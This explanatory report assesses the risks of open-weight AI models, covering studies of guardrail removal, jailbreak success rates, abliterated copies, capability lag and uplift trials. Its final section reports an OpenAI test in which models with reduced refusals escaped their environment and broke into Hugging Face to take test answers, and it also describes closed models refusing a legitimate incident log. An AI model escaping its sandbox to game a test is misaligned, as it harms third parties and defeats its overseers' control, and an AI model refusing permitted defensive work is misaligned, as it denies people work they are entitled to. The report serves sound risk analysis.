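The knowledge questions come from an existing multiple-choice test on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Most are harmless on their own, so models rarely refuse them. The harmful requests are 1,111 open-ended questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. For these, the researchers recorded only whether the model complied.

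For example, suppose a small model answers 50% of the knowledge questions correctly and a large one 80%, and each complies with 5% of harmful requests. Multiplying the two rates gives effective dangerous capabilities of 0.025 and 0.04, both close to zero. If someone removes the guardrails and each model then complies with 90% of the requests, the small model rises to 0.45 and the large one to 0.72. The large model rises more because it has more knowledge, since the refusals of both models were equally strong and equally easy to remove.

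The real results are similar. The researchers tested Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion weights and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion. The table shows the biology results for Llama 3 before and after fine-tuning to remove refusals. The last three columns are calculated from the published scores.

| Llama 3 model, by number of weights | Knowledge questions correct after removal | Harmful requests answered, before | Harmful requests answered, after | Effective dangerous capability, before | Effective dangerous capability, after | Safety gap |
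|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 57% | 2% | 58% | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| 3 billion | 67% | 3% | 70% | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| 8 billion | 73% | 0% | 73% | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 70 billion (Llama 3.3) | 82% | 18% | 78% | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| 405 billion | 85% | 3% | 80% | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.65 |

The gap generally widens with model size, but it narrows at 70 billion weights because that model already answered 18% of the harmful requests as released. A narrow gap can therefore mean either that a model is harmless without its guardrails or that its guardrails were poor to begin with. The smallest Qwen model, an extreme case, complied with about three-quarters of the biology requests before anyone altered it, and fine-tuning made it less willing to comply and less knowledgeable.

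In the Qwen family, the gap in compliance between released and fine-tuned models widens with size, largely because the bigger released models refuse more often. The 72-billion-weight model complied with 21% of the biology requests as released, far fewer than the smallest model, but with 92% after fine-tuning. Tests of only the released versions would have suggested that Qwen models become safer as they grow. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore think that testing a model with its guardrails in place is misleading when attackers can remove them.

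Fine-tuning typically lowered the models' scores on harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, though larger models lost less, and the 405-billion-weight Llama lost only 5. A different method, which edits the weights without further training, caused almost no such loss. After that edit, the 8-billion-weight Llama complied with 98% of the biology requests, and its trivia score fell from 93% to 92%. The researchers could not get this method to work on the smallest Qwen or the largest Llama.

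Removing guardrails reportedly takes relatively little computing power. A single server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips was enough even for the largest Llama, though the model had to be compressed first. Such a server is far more powerful than a home computer, but a company or university laboratory can rent one. A small model needs much less hardware.

The estimate probably overstates the absolute danger. Guessing on a four-option test gets about a quarter of the answers right, so a model that knew nothing and refused nothing would still score about 0.25. The researchers also warn that models may be worse at answering dangerous questions than at answering the harmless ones in the knowledge test. Neither problem much affects the study's most useful comparison, which is between the same model before and after its guardrails are removed.

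Neither study tested the largest current models. Kimi K3 has about seven times as many weights as the largest Llama, and a model that size is harder to alter and to run. Neither study shows any sign that refusals become harder to remove as models grow, but Adam Hadley is still right that nobody has published such a test for the newest large models. FAR.AI was involved in both studies, since some of its staff worked on TamperBench, so the two are not fully independent.

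### Guardrails that nobody has altered

An attacker may be able to bypass a model's guardrails with prompts alone, without changing its weights. In *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) at Cisco, which sells AI security products, tested eight unmodified open-weight models from different developers. They sent each model 1,024 single prompts and also held longer conversations in which an automated attacker adapted to the model's replies. Another language model judged whether each attack had succeeded.

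| Open-weight model | Single prompts that succeeded | Conversations that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | 22.0% | 92.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.7% | 87.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 12.7% | 86.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 18.1% | 79.7% |
| Phi-4 | 6.4% | 54.2% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 7.4% | 48.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 6.4% | 39.7% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 15.3% | 25.9% |

Attacks spread over a conversation succeeded 64% of the time on average, and single-prompt attacks 13%. Chang and colleagues attribute the differences between models to their developers' priorities, arguing that Google and OpenAI put more work into safety while Meta and Mistral leave more of it to whoever deploys the model. This explanation is plausible, but they inferred it from the companies' own documents. Google's Gemma is also by far the smallest of the eight models, so it differs from the others in more than its developer's priorities.

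Cisco sells the kind of protection its report recommends buying, so it has an interest in these results. The report also warns that its automated judge may have produced false positives and negatives. It counts any answer that breaks a model's rules as a success, including one that reveals private instructions, so a 90% success rate does not mean that a model gave dangerous help nine times out of ten.

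Closed models did not do uniformly better when Cisco tested them the following year. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) ran similar attacks on 15 closed models without the filters that a finished product might add. In longer conversations, the attacks' success rate ranged from 7.9% against Amazon's Nova 2 Lite to 88.3% against the weakest model. It was 11.2% against Claude Opus 4.5, 24.7% against GPT-5.4 and 73.4% against Gemini 3 Pro. The two sets of tests used different prompts, so small differences between their results mean little, but the ranges overlap widely. Whether a model's weights are public is evidently a poor guide to how well its developer trained it to refuse.

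The main advantage of closed models comes from the safeguards around the model. Experts at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, look for universal jailbreaks, which work on a whole range of harmful requests. By December 2025, when the institute published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, they had found one for every system they tested, but the time it took had changed. They jailbroke one model, released in 2024 or 2025, in 10 minutes with a publicly known method. Another model, released six months later, took more than 7 hours of expert work and required a new attack. Both tests concerned biological misuse, which companies defend against most heavily.

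In *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), Xander Davies, who works on these tests, warned against generalising from the longer time. He said that one model took about 5 hours to bypass on biology but about 10 minutes on other harmful subjects, and that times for recent models from different companies ranged from about 30 minutes to 5 hours. He credited the improvement to deliberate investment, such as separate classifiers that check conversations, and saw little sign that models become robust just by becoming more intelligent.

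Davies also reported much less progress where attackers hold the weights. The UK AI Security Institute found that attacks on open-weight models were much faster than attacks on well-defended closed models, but took about as long as attacks on closed models from less careful companies. A closed model therefore has an advantage only if its developer builds the extra defences.

In newer tests, FAR.AI found that closed models now differ widely in how well they resist jailbreaks. It combined more than 60 publicly known techniques into 1,500 attacks on each of four models, covering chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons as well as cyberattacks. According to the press release *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI spent more than $14,200 without finding one for Claude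 Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. An expert who invents new techniques might still succeed, as the British testers did.

### A bypass can be repaired, a removal cannot

Testers who get past a closed model's guardrails can report the method so the developer can block it, as Davies's team did several times with OpenAI and Anthropic. The developer of an open-weight model can't repair copies people already have.

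This changes how much work an attack takes over time. Suppose a closed model's developer blocks each bypass a month after an attacker starts using it, and each new one takes seven hours of expert work to find. A year of access then takes 12 bypasses and 84 hours of work, or more if the defences improve. With an open-weight model, someone has to remove the refusals only once. They can then publish the altered weights for people with no technical skill to download.

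The difference is smaller if a closed model's developer is slow or careless. A bypass that its finder keeps private may work for months, and one that spreads publicly can help thousands of people before the developer reacts. An unguarded copy also stays only as capable as its model was at release, while closed models improve, so an attacker who wants the most capable model may still have to keep looking for bypasses.

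Closed developers are starting to fix jailbreaks more systematically. In 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. The scale scores a jailbreak from 0 to 3 on how much ability it gives an attacker, how many kinds of attack it covers, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. Teams at different companies could use these scores to decide what to fix first, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*.

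A jailbreak gets the top score for ability if it makes the model about as useful for cyberattacks as one with no safeguards, such as an open-weight copy whose guardrails have been removed. It scores 0 if it offers nothing beyond what existing models and tools already provide. As more capable open-weight models lose their refusals, a bypass that once seemed serious could drop to 0, because attackers could already download an equivalent model.

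### How many modified copies there are

Hugging Face held about 600 copies modified to remove their guardrails in 2024 and over 6,000 in May 2026. Many have "abliterated" or "uncensored" in their names. The count has to rely on uploaders' descriptions because nobody tests millions of models to see which ones still refuse requests. It misses copies that people never labelled or published, and it may include failed attempts and several compressed versions of the same model.

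Even 6,000 modified copies are a tiny part of a library of more than 3 million models, and some of the tenfold growth must come from the growth of the library. But the number of copies is a poor measure of access, because a person needs only one good copy of a capable model. If volunteers modify each important model soon after its release, later copies add almost nothing to what an attacker can do.

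The developer of one removal tool has claimed 13 million downloads. The developer has an interest in showing that the tool is popular, and nobody appears to have checked the number independently. Even if it is right, it is less than 1% of the 2.04 billion downloads that Lambert and Brand counted for the main open language models, although the two figures cover different periods and may count downloads differently.

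In January 2026, SentinelOne, a cybersecurity company, and Censys, which maps internet-connected devices, published a survey that gives a rough idea of how people run such models. Over 293 days, they found about 175,000 publicly accessible machines in 130 countries running Ollama, a popular program for operating open-weight models. Far fewer were online at any one time because the total is cumulative, and a machine whose address changed could have been counted twice.

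Most of these machines ran ordinary models. On about 200 of them, the researchers found standing instructions that told the model to ignore its guardrails. That count is a minimum, since they could read the instructions on only some of the machines. Such instructions are also different from altered weights. The survey doesn't cover models on private networks or laptops, which is where a careful attacker would run one.

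The larger problem with exposed machines is that strangers can use them. An attacker who finds one doesn't need to buy hardware or open an account with a company that might close it. Any record of the requests is on somebody else's computer. An ordinary model on such a machine may still refuse a harmful request, but no developer is watching for repeated attempts. Unlike download figures, the survey covers only models that someone had set up to run.

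### Why downloads do not measure harm

Download counts for modified copies have the same faults as those for ordinary models, and they do not show whether anyone used a copy or for what purpose.

People also have harmless reasons for wanting a model that doesn't refuse. A novelist may want help with a murder scene, and a security researcher may need to study malicious code that a cautious model won't discuss. Others are annoyed by unnecessary refusals or, like Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, object to a company setting the limits. No one has published a count of how many people want these models for such reasons and how many are attackers.

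The risk from a modified copy also depends on how capable it is. A copy with 1 billion weights may answer every question but get most of the difficult ones wrong. Small models account for most downloads in general, and if the same is true of modified copies, most of the 13 million downloads would be of models that could not help much with a serious attack. A few hundred downloads of a much larger model could pose a greater risk.

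Harm can also occur without adding to the download count. A capable group can remove a model's refusals itself and never publish the result, or pay for access to a copy on someone else's server. An attacker may not even need a modified copy, since Cisco's conversations often got past the refusals of unmodified models. Download figures could therefore rise sharply without any increase in attacks, and a few dangerous people could get what they needed without a noticeable change in those figures.

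## What an unguarded open-weight model adds for an attacker

A person with a modified copy of a model can expect it to answer almost any question. The copy makes that person more dangerous only if the answers help them do something they could not otherwise do as well, as quickly or as cheaply. This gain is the model's uplift for that person. Marginal risk applies the same idea to a whole release by comparing the harm people would probably cause with and without it.

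### The answer depends on the baseline

Any estimate of marginal risk needs a baseline, meaning the tools an attacker would use if the model did not exist. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of completing some difficult step with a search engine, 25% with last year's open-weight model, 30% with a new open-weight model and 40% with a closed model whose guardrails they have bypassed. The new model adds 20 percentage points over search, 5 over the older model and nothing over the closed one. All three comparisons are correct, so people who disagree about a release can each choose the baseline that supports their position.

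By comparing a model with a search engine, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann in effect claims that the first of these gains is small. But few attackers now have to choose between a new model and a search engine, because they can already download older models that don't refuse requests. An older open-weight model is therefore the natural baseline for a developer deciding on another release, since attackers will keep their copies whatever the developer does.

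A closed model belongs in the baseline only for attackers who can get past its guardrails and keep doing so. FAR.AI cheaply found a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 but found none for Claude Fable 5. An open-weight model as capable as the strongest closed models would add a great deal for most attackers if all those closed models resisted jailbreaks as well as Claude Fable 5, but less if even one were as easy to bypass as Grok 4.5. One company's poor guardrails can therefore lower the marginal risk of another company's release.

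The older-model baseline also rises with every release, as Özcan and colleagues object. In its late 2025 evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, for example, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, compared several open-weight models on CVE-Bench, which tests whether a model can exploit known flaws in web applications. DeepSeek's original R1, from January 2025, scored 26.7%, followed by an updated R1 in May at 36.0%, gpt-oss in August at 42.2%, and Kimi K2 Thinking in November at 50.5%. None of the later releases raised the best score by as much as 10 percentage points, yet it nearly doubled in under ten months. A reviewer who compared each model only with the best one before it might have approved them all.

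Reviewers therefore need to measure the gain over the latest models to inform their current decision. They also need the gain over a fixed baseline, such as what attackers could do at the start of 2025, to see how far the danger has grown.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

The most thorough published attempt by a developer to measure marginal risk before a release is OpenAI's test of gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with machine learning expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but unable to build such a model from scratch. Acting as that attacker, they trained the larger gpt-oss model until it refused almost nothing, and trained it further to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

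They compared the result with three open-weight models that attackers could already download (an updated DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with o3, a closed OpenAI model. For biology they used a version of o3 that does not refuse, to approximate what someone might get by jailbreaking the public one. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" capability level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices enough extra help to create known biological threats.

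The harmful training made a large difference in biology. On one set of questions about the stages of a biological attack, gpt-oss as released scored zero because it refused to answer. After training, it scored higher than the human experts, who scored about 20%, but it fell short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse than o3 on the rest.

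The modified gpt-oss was generally the strongest of the open-weight models in biology, though often by a small margin. In tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, it scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with web access. The lead was clearer on a new test of laboratory troubleshooting, where even the original gpt-oss beat the other open-weight models by more than chance would explain. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability but would not substantially advance what was already available.

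The cybersecurity training helped very little. The model's score on professional-level hacking puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. No model completed an attack on any of the simulated networks without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach too early, which more hacking practice did not fix. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of them. An attacker could make that many attempts against software on their own computer, but would struggle to do so unnoticed on someone else's network.

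OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that an internal safety group reviewed the tests and agreed that even the modified model had not reached the High level in either field.

The researchers gave the harmful training only to gpt-oss. The other open-weight models would probably have done better with the same training, so the true lead of gpt-oss was probably smaller, which strengthens the test's conclusion. Other limits weaken it. The training data was small, the tools were simple, and most of the tests used harmless tasks as stand-ins for dangerous ones. A determined government might have got more out of the model. OpenAI was also testing a product it wanted to release, although SecureBio provided some outside check.

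Wallace and colleagues warned developers not to rely on marginal risk alone, since small increases can add up. They thought that even small open-weight models might eventually reach the High level. OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent, one of its closed products, as High in biology in July 2025, so the reassurance about gpt-oss would last only until open-weight models caught up.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

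Capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. To measure it, researchers usually test an open-weight model, find the earliest closed model with a similar score, and count the months between the two release dates.

Most estimates put open-weight models four to eight months behind the leading models. The UK AI Security Institute gave that range in December 2025, using other organisations' data. In May 2026, Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, estimated the lag at about four months. The same month, CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models.

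CAISI's method treats models as students and test tasks as exam questions. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and takes the probability that the model solves the task to be

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI estimated model ability and task difficulty from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. It put both on a scale where a model has a 50% chance at a task whose difficulty equals its ability, and 200 extra points of ability triple the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, a difference that multiplies the odds by about 12. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

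On the tests DeepSeek chose, its model looked only about two months behind. CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results and included some non-public ones, which makes its estimate more credible. But CAISI is part of the US government, which is competing with China. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggested that the agency probably had a political agenda, and noted that an independent index showed a roughly constant gap between the two countries, while CAISI's chart showed a widening one.

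The lag also varies by subject. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly answered 90% of a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 96% for GPT-5.5. It solved an estimated 32% of CAISI's hacking puzzles, compared with 71% for GPT-5.5. The average lag over five subjects can therefore be well above or below the lag in a particular kind of dangerous knowledge.

The best source on cyberattacks is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026. It used two kinds of test. In the first, models had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, also open-weight, matched one from five months earlier. In the second, models had to attack a simulated network from start to finish without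 human help. GLM-5.2 got about as far as a model almost seven months older, while DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed model from seven months earlier that had not been among the leaders.

AISI concluded that the cyber lag was four to seven months, down from the six to ten months it had measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It trusted the results from short tasks more than those from simulated networks, because it had only a few simulated networks. It also thought it had slightly underestimated the open-weight models, since it had not tried to get the best possible performance from them.

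Price partly offsets the difference in ability. At advertised prices, one long attempt to attack a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could make about 71 attempts with DeepSeek V4 Pro for the price of one with Claude Opus 4.5. The extra attempts help only if the model sometimes succeeds and failed attempts do not alert the defenders.

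### Have open-weight models reached the abilities of April 2026?

AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in models' cyber ability in April 2026, when it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. If open-weight models trail by four to seven months, they would probably reach this level between August and November 2026. *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, warned in June that they might soon reach it.

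Kimi K3 came out in July, shortly before that period. The British and American institutes tested it together and published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They used ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in turning known flaws in Chrome's code into working attacks, and a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Attacking that network takes 32 steps, which the institutes estimate would take a human expert about 20 hours.

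| Model | ExploitBench score | Average step reached on the network, out of 32 | Complete attacks on the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 24% | 11 | None recorded |
| Kimi K3 | 32% | 17 | 1 in 10 attempts |
| Leading American closed models | 76% | 28.5 | 6 or 7 in 10 attempts for the best two |

The American ExploitBench average comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

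Kimi K3 therefore partly matched the closed models but was much less reliable. Its one complete attack matters because only closed models had completed one in the institutes' earlier tests. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it a way in. However, the simulated network has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers built in a route for the attack.

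The exploit test showed a wider gap. The most serious kind of exploit lets an attacker run any code on the victim's machine. The leading American models produced one for about 20 of the 41 flaws, and Kimi K3 for none. A week after Kimi K3's release, Semafor's *It's time to learn to live with open-source AI* argued that Chinese open-weight models did not yet appear capable of much damage. The exploit results support that view, but a small business with a network like the one Kimi K3 broke through has more reason to worry.

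The institutes switched off the American models' system-level guardrails for these tests, so an ordinary customer could not have used those models in the same way. Kimi K3's own guardrails did not stop it from attempting either task. For an attacker who cannot bypass a well-defended closed model, Kimi K3 adds whatever it can do beyond the open-weight model they had before, and it was clearly better than GLM-5.2.

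Based on the lag, an open-weight model should have matched Claude Mythos Preview at cyberattacks by now. One may have, but neither the Kimi K3 results nor a pattern in past release dates can settle the question. AISI cautioned that its estimate did not predict whether open-weight developers could repeat the jump of April 2026. The lag could lengthen if that jump depended on methods or computing power that they lack, or shrink if they can copy it cheaply.

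### Novices in a laboratory

Test scores can overstate how much a model helps a person. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) reports that DeepSeek R1 correctly answered over 90% of a multiple-choice test of offensive cyber knowledge, but in CAISI's tests the original R1 solved only 16.7% of Cybench, a set of practical hacking puzzles. The gap between knowledge and practical skill may be even wider in biology, where someone has to work with living cells by hand.

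*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models help novices do laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without instruction on five laboratory tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

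The models were closed ones from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but the researchers arranged access without the safety classifiers that normally screen requests. The trial therefore gives some idea of how much an equally capable open-weight model could help a beginner.

The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference far too small to be meaningful. The clearest gain on a single task was in growing cells, where 68.8% of those with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without. That difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

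People with models did tend to get further before they failed, and they were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After the trial, the researchers pooled results from all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Models could therefore have been anything from a modest hindrance to a substantial help, but a tenfold increase in success is very unlikely.

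The trial was too small to rule out a meaningful effect on the main measure. Its designers had expected about 19% of people without models and 40% of people with them to finish the three tasks. Because so few in either group succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the models were useless, but better evidence that they did not turn beginners into competent virologists.

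Participants' chat records help explain why. The models gave useful instructions for routine procedures such as growing cells but often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and reagents for assembling genetic material, mistakes that a beginner could not easily spot. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows what a healthy dish of cells looks like. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

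Unlike the trial's participants, an attacker would have to obtain a fully equipped laboratory and materials, which the researchers supplied. But an attacker who was a trained biologist could recognise a model's errors and ask better questions than the participants did. The Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' industry group, helped fund the trial and had a seat on its advisory board. The funding is little reason to doubt the findings, because the researchers registered their main measure in advance and the people who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

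CAISI's lag estimate put DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from April 2026, at about the level of GPT-5, which participants could use for the last two weeks of the trial. If general ability carries over to laboratory advice, open-weight models of spring 2026 would have given beginners roughly the modest help seen in the trial. The trial is much weaker evidence about later models, which may make fewer of the mistakes that held the participants back.

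### Requests a terrorist might make

Much terrorist planning requires no laboratory, so biology is a poor guide to it. In July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism, Adam Hadley's organisation, ran a pilot of its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark to test how models respond to a wider range of requests. It graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models, 23 open-weight and four closed. The requests covered 26 of the 152 kinds of terrorist misuse the organisation had identified.

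Almost a third of the answers gave meaningful help beyond what a web search would find. For each request, Tech Against Terrorism used an automated program to run equivalent searches and gather what a competent person could find in a comparable time. Graders then assessed how much the model's answer added. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects, they also had to consider whether the answer was accurate, because a confident but wrong answer doesn't help an attacker.

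Comparing a model's answers with what an automated search finds online is a better standard than counting refusals, because a model can agree to help and then say nothing useful. In the pilot, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer about explosives or about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons that went beyond what the search found online. But a patient specialist might find more than the automated search did, which would make the models' contribution smaller. The pilot also graded only text and did not test whether a person could carry out a plan with it.

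Each request was a single message with no follow-up and no attempt at a jailbreak, so the organisation regards its figures as minimums. Models complied with 17% of requests that stated an intention to cause harm, and with 42% when the same requests gave research as the reason instead. The models fully refused 57% of all requests and answered another 15% after warning about the danger.

Models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of requests about subjects such as planning and avoiding detection. This unevenness matters for ordinary terrorism because terrorist groups spend far more of their time on these less alarming subjects than on explosives.

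Only two of the 27 models were copies modified to remove their guardrails, and they complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. Most of the help in the pilot therefore came from models with their guardrails in place, so the overall figure of a third does not measure what removing guardrails adds. It also doesn't show what a new open-weight release would add over an older one, because the baseline was search.

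Terrorism researchers disagree about how much such help matters. Andrew Glazzard, David McIlhatton and Paul Martin argued in 2026 that AI makes terrorists more efficient without transforming what they can do, and that terrorists have historically preferred technology that is cheap, simple and easy to get. Hadley accepts much of this argument but draws the opposite conclusion, because a modified model on a private computer is also cheap and simple, and no company can see or cut off its use. He also thinks that small amounts of advice and encouragement over a long conversation can push an isolated person towards violence, even if no single answer is decisive. A test that grades one answer at a time would miss this effect.

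### Recorded misuse and why there is so little of it

By July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism had listed more than 30 cases in which AI gave practical help in a real plot or attack. The cases involved at least 11 AI tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths. The list shows that attackers use AI, but a link to AI does not mean an attack would have failed without it. The totals also do not separate open-weight models from closed ones.

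Reports specifically about models without guardrails are mostly anecdotes. WXXI News collected three in 2026. Several people on the social network X said they had used modified models to generate pornography. The Counter Extremism Project, a nonprofit, found someone in a chat room for Islamic State supporters who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research the explosives needed to destroy a building. Alice, an AI security company, found a cybercrime forum user who wanted a model's help with scam calls. Another user recommended Weidmann's program Heretic to that person.

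None of these examples proves much about harm. The people on X have little reason to lie, but pornography need not hurt anyone unless it depicts real people or children. The chat-room claim could have been a boast, and the word "uncensored" does not identify the model or show that its answer was right. The forum exchange is the most convincing evidence of criminal interest, because the users were talking to each other rather than to a journalist. But it shows a recommendation, not a completed fraud, and Alice sells services that appeal more to people who worry about such things.

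De Gregorio also describes a criminal product, Xanthorox AI, which sellers offered on hidden internet forums in early 2025. It was built for cyberattacks and designed to run on private machines. Its appearance suggests that some criminals want to avoid AI companies' servers, but an advertisement is poor evidence of what a product can do or how many people bought it.

Private use leaves few records because no developer or host receives the requests. De Gregorio adds that an attacker can disable watermarks, the hidden signals that some developers put in a model's output to make it recognisable. The victim of a phishing email may suspect that AI wrote it but can rarely tell which model. Even lawful use is hard to follow. A joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models were already common across the American economy and that much of this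 use was hard to track.

Investigators can sometimes find traces of a model's use on a seized computer or in the logs of a company that rented out servers. This evidence usually appears months after the event, and only when the police already have a suspect. No major attack using an open-weight model has been confirmed, which is some comfort because a catastrophe would be hard to hide, but this is little evidence that the models haven't been used for fraud, stalking or failed plots.

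In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that people had used Claude "in ways that could support" work on biological weapons, a case that CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* mentioned the following month. The case is evidence that closed models can be misused too. But Anthropic could notice the misuse, whereas Moonshot AI would have seen nothing if the same people had used a private copy of Kimi K3. Disclosed cases will therefore tend to involve closed models even if open-weight models are misused just as often, so counting them cannot show which kind is more dangerous.

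## Whether open weights help defenders more than attackers

Open-weight models give the same abilities to people who protect computer systems and people who attack them. Those who expect defenders to come out ahead are making a claim about speed. They think that wide access lets defenders find and repair weaknesses faster than attackers can exploit them. For one flaw in one system, they are right if

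time to find the flaw + time to write a repair + time to install it < time for an attacker to find the flaw and exploit it.

A model that speeds up attackers and defenders equally can still leave a system exposed if repairs take as long as before. If defenders would need 60 days to find a flaw and 30 more to write and install the repair, and attackers would need 100 days to get ready to exploit it, the defenders would finish 10 days ahead. If a new model halved both the defenders' search and the attackers' preparation, the defenders would finish after 60 days but the attackers would be ready after 50, leaving the system exposed for 10 days. If the repair took only 10 days, the defenders would still finish first.

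Wide access therefore favours defenders only if they have the money to run a capable model and the skill to judge its output. Someone must also write fixes quickly and get them to the systems at risk, since attackers can look for any system its owner has neglected.

### How Hugging Face came to use GLM-5.2

The case that supporters of open weights cite most began with a test at OpenAI in July 2026. The company was measuring how well several of its models could attack software, so it had reduced their refusals and switched off the usual classifiers. OpenAI (2026) later reported that the test environment had no direct internet access, but the models got out by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in a program that fetches software packages. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, broke into its systems and took the answers from a production database. *Hugging Face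 drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) dates the attack from 9 to 13 July.

Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring flagged the intrusion. To learn what the intruder had done, investigators had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they first sent the log to leading closed models, but the providers' guardrails blocked it because it was full of real attack commands and malicious code. After Hugging Face published a longer account, Forlini reported that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

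The investigators then ran GLM-5.2, Zhipu's open-weight model, on their own servers. They used it to reconstruct the sequence of events, trace which credentials the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face estimated that this took hours instead of the usual days.

This is good evidence of over-refusal, which happens when a guardrail blocks a legitimate request. An investigator and an attacker may submit the same commands, so a filter that examines only the text has little basis for telling them apart. Simply loosening the filter would be risky, because attackers have tricked models by posing as defenders, according to CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*. Over-refusal can also affect more ordinary work. *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton, 2026) describes how Anthropic's programming tool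 blocked a question about new configuration options in Git, a program that tracks changes to code. These two anecdotes do not establish how often over-refusal happens.

Keeping the analysis private would have been valuable even if the closed models had done it, because the log referred to credentials for Hugging Face's systems. None of those credentials left the company's servers. Exame's *Como um modelo de IA chinês salvou a Hugging Face* (2026) concluded that GLM-5.2's advantage was control rather than performance. Hugging Face advises other organisations to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own machines before an incident.

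Hugging Face's disclosure credits GLM-5.2 only with the log analysis, though some accounts gave the model a larger role. CNA wrote that Hugging Face had used it to "rein in" a rogue agent, and OpenAI wrote that open models had helped with containment. The other work listed in the disclosure is familiar to any security team: closing the flaws, rebuilding the affected machines and replacing credentials. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* also presents the lasting lessons as older than AI, such as isolating anything that runs code, but it warns defenders not to assume their tools will accept real attack material.

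Hugging Face is also an unusual victim. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion weights, according to Forkast, and would need about 370 gigabytes of memory even at half a byte per weight. A company that hosts AI models has the servers and staff to run it, but a small hospital probably has neither. Hugging Face's business depends on open models, and nobody outside the company has checked its estimate of the time saved. The company added that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

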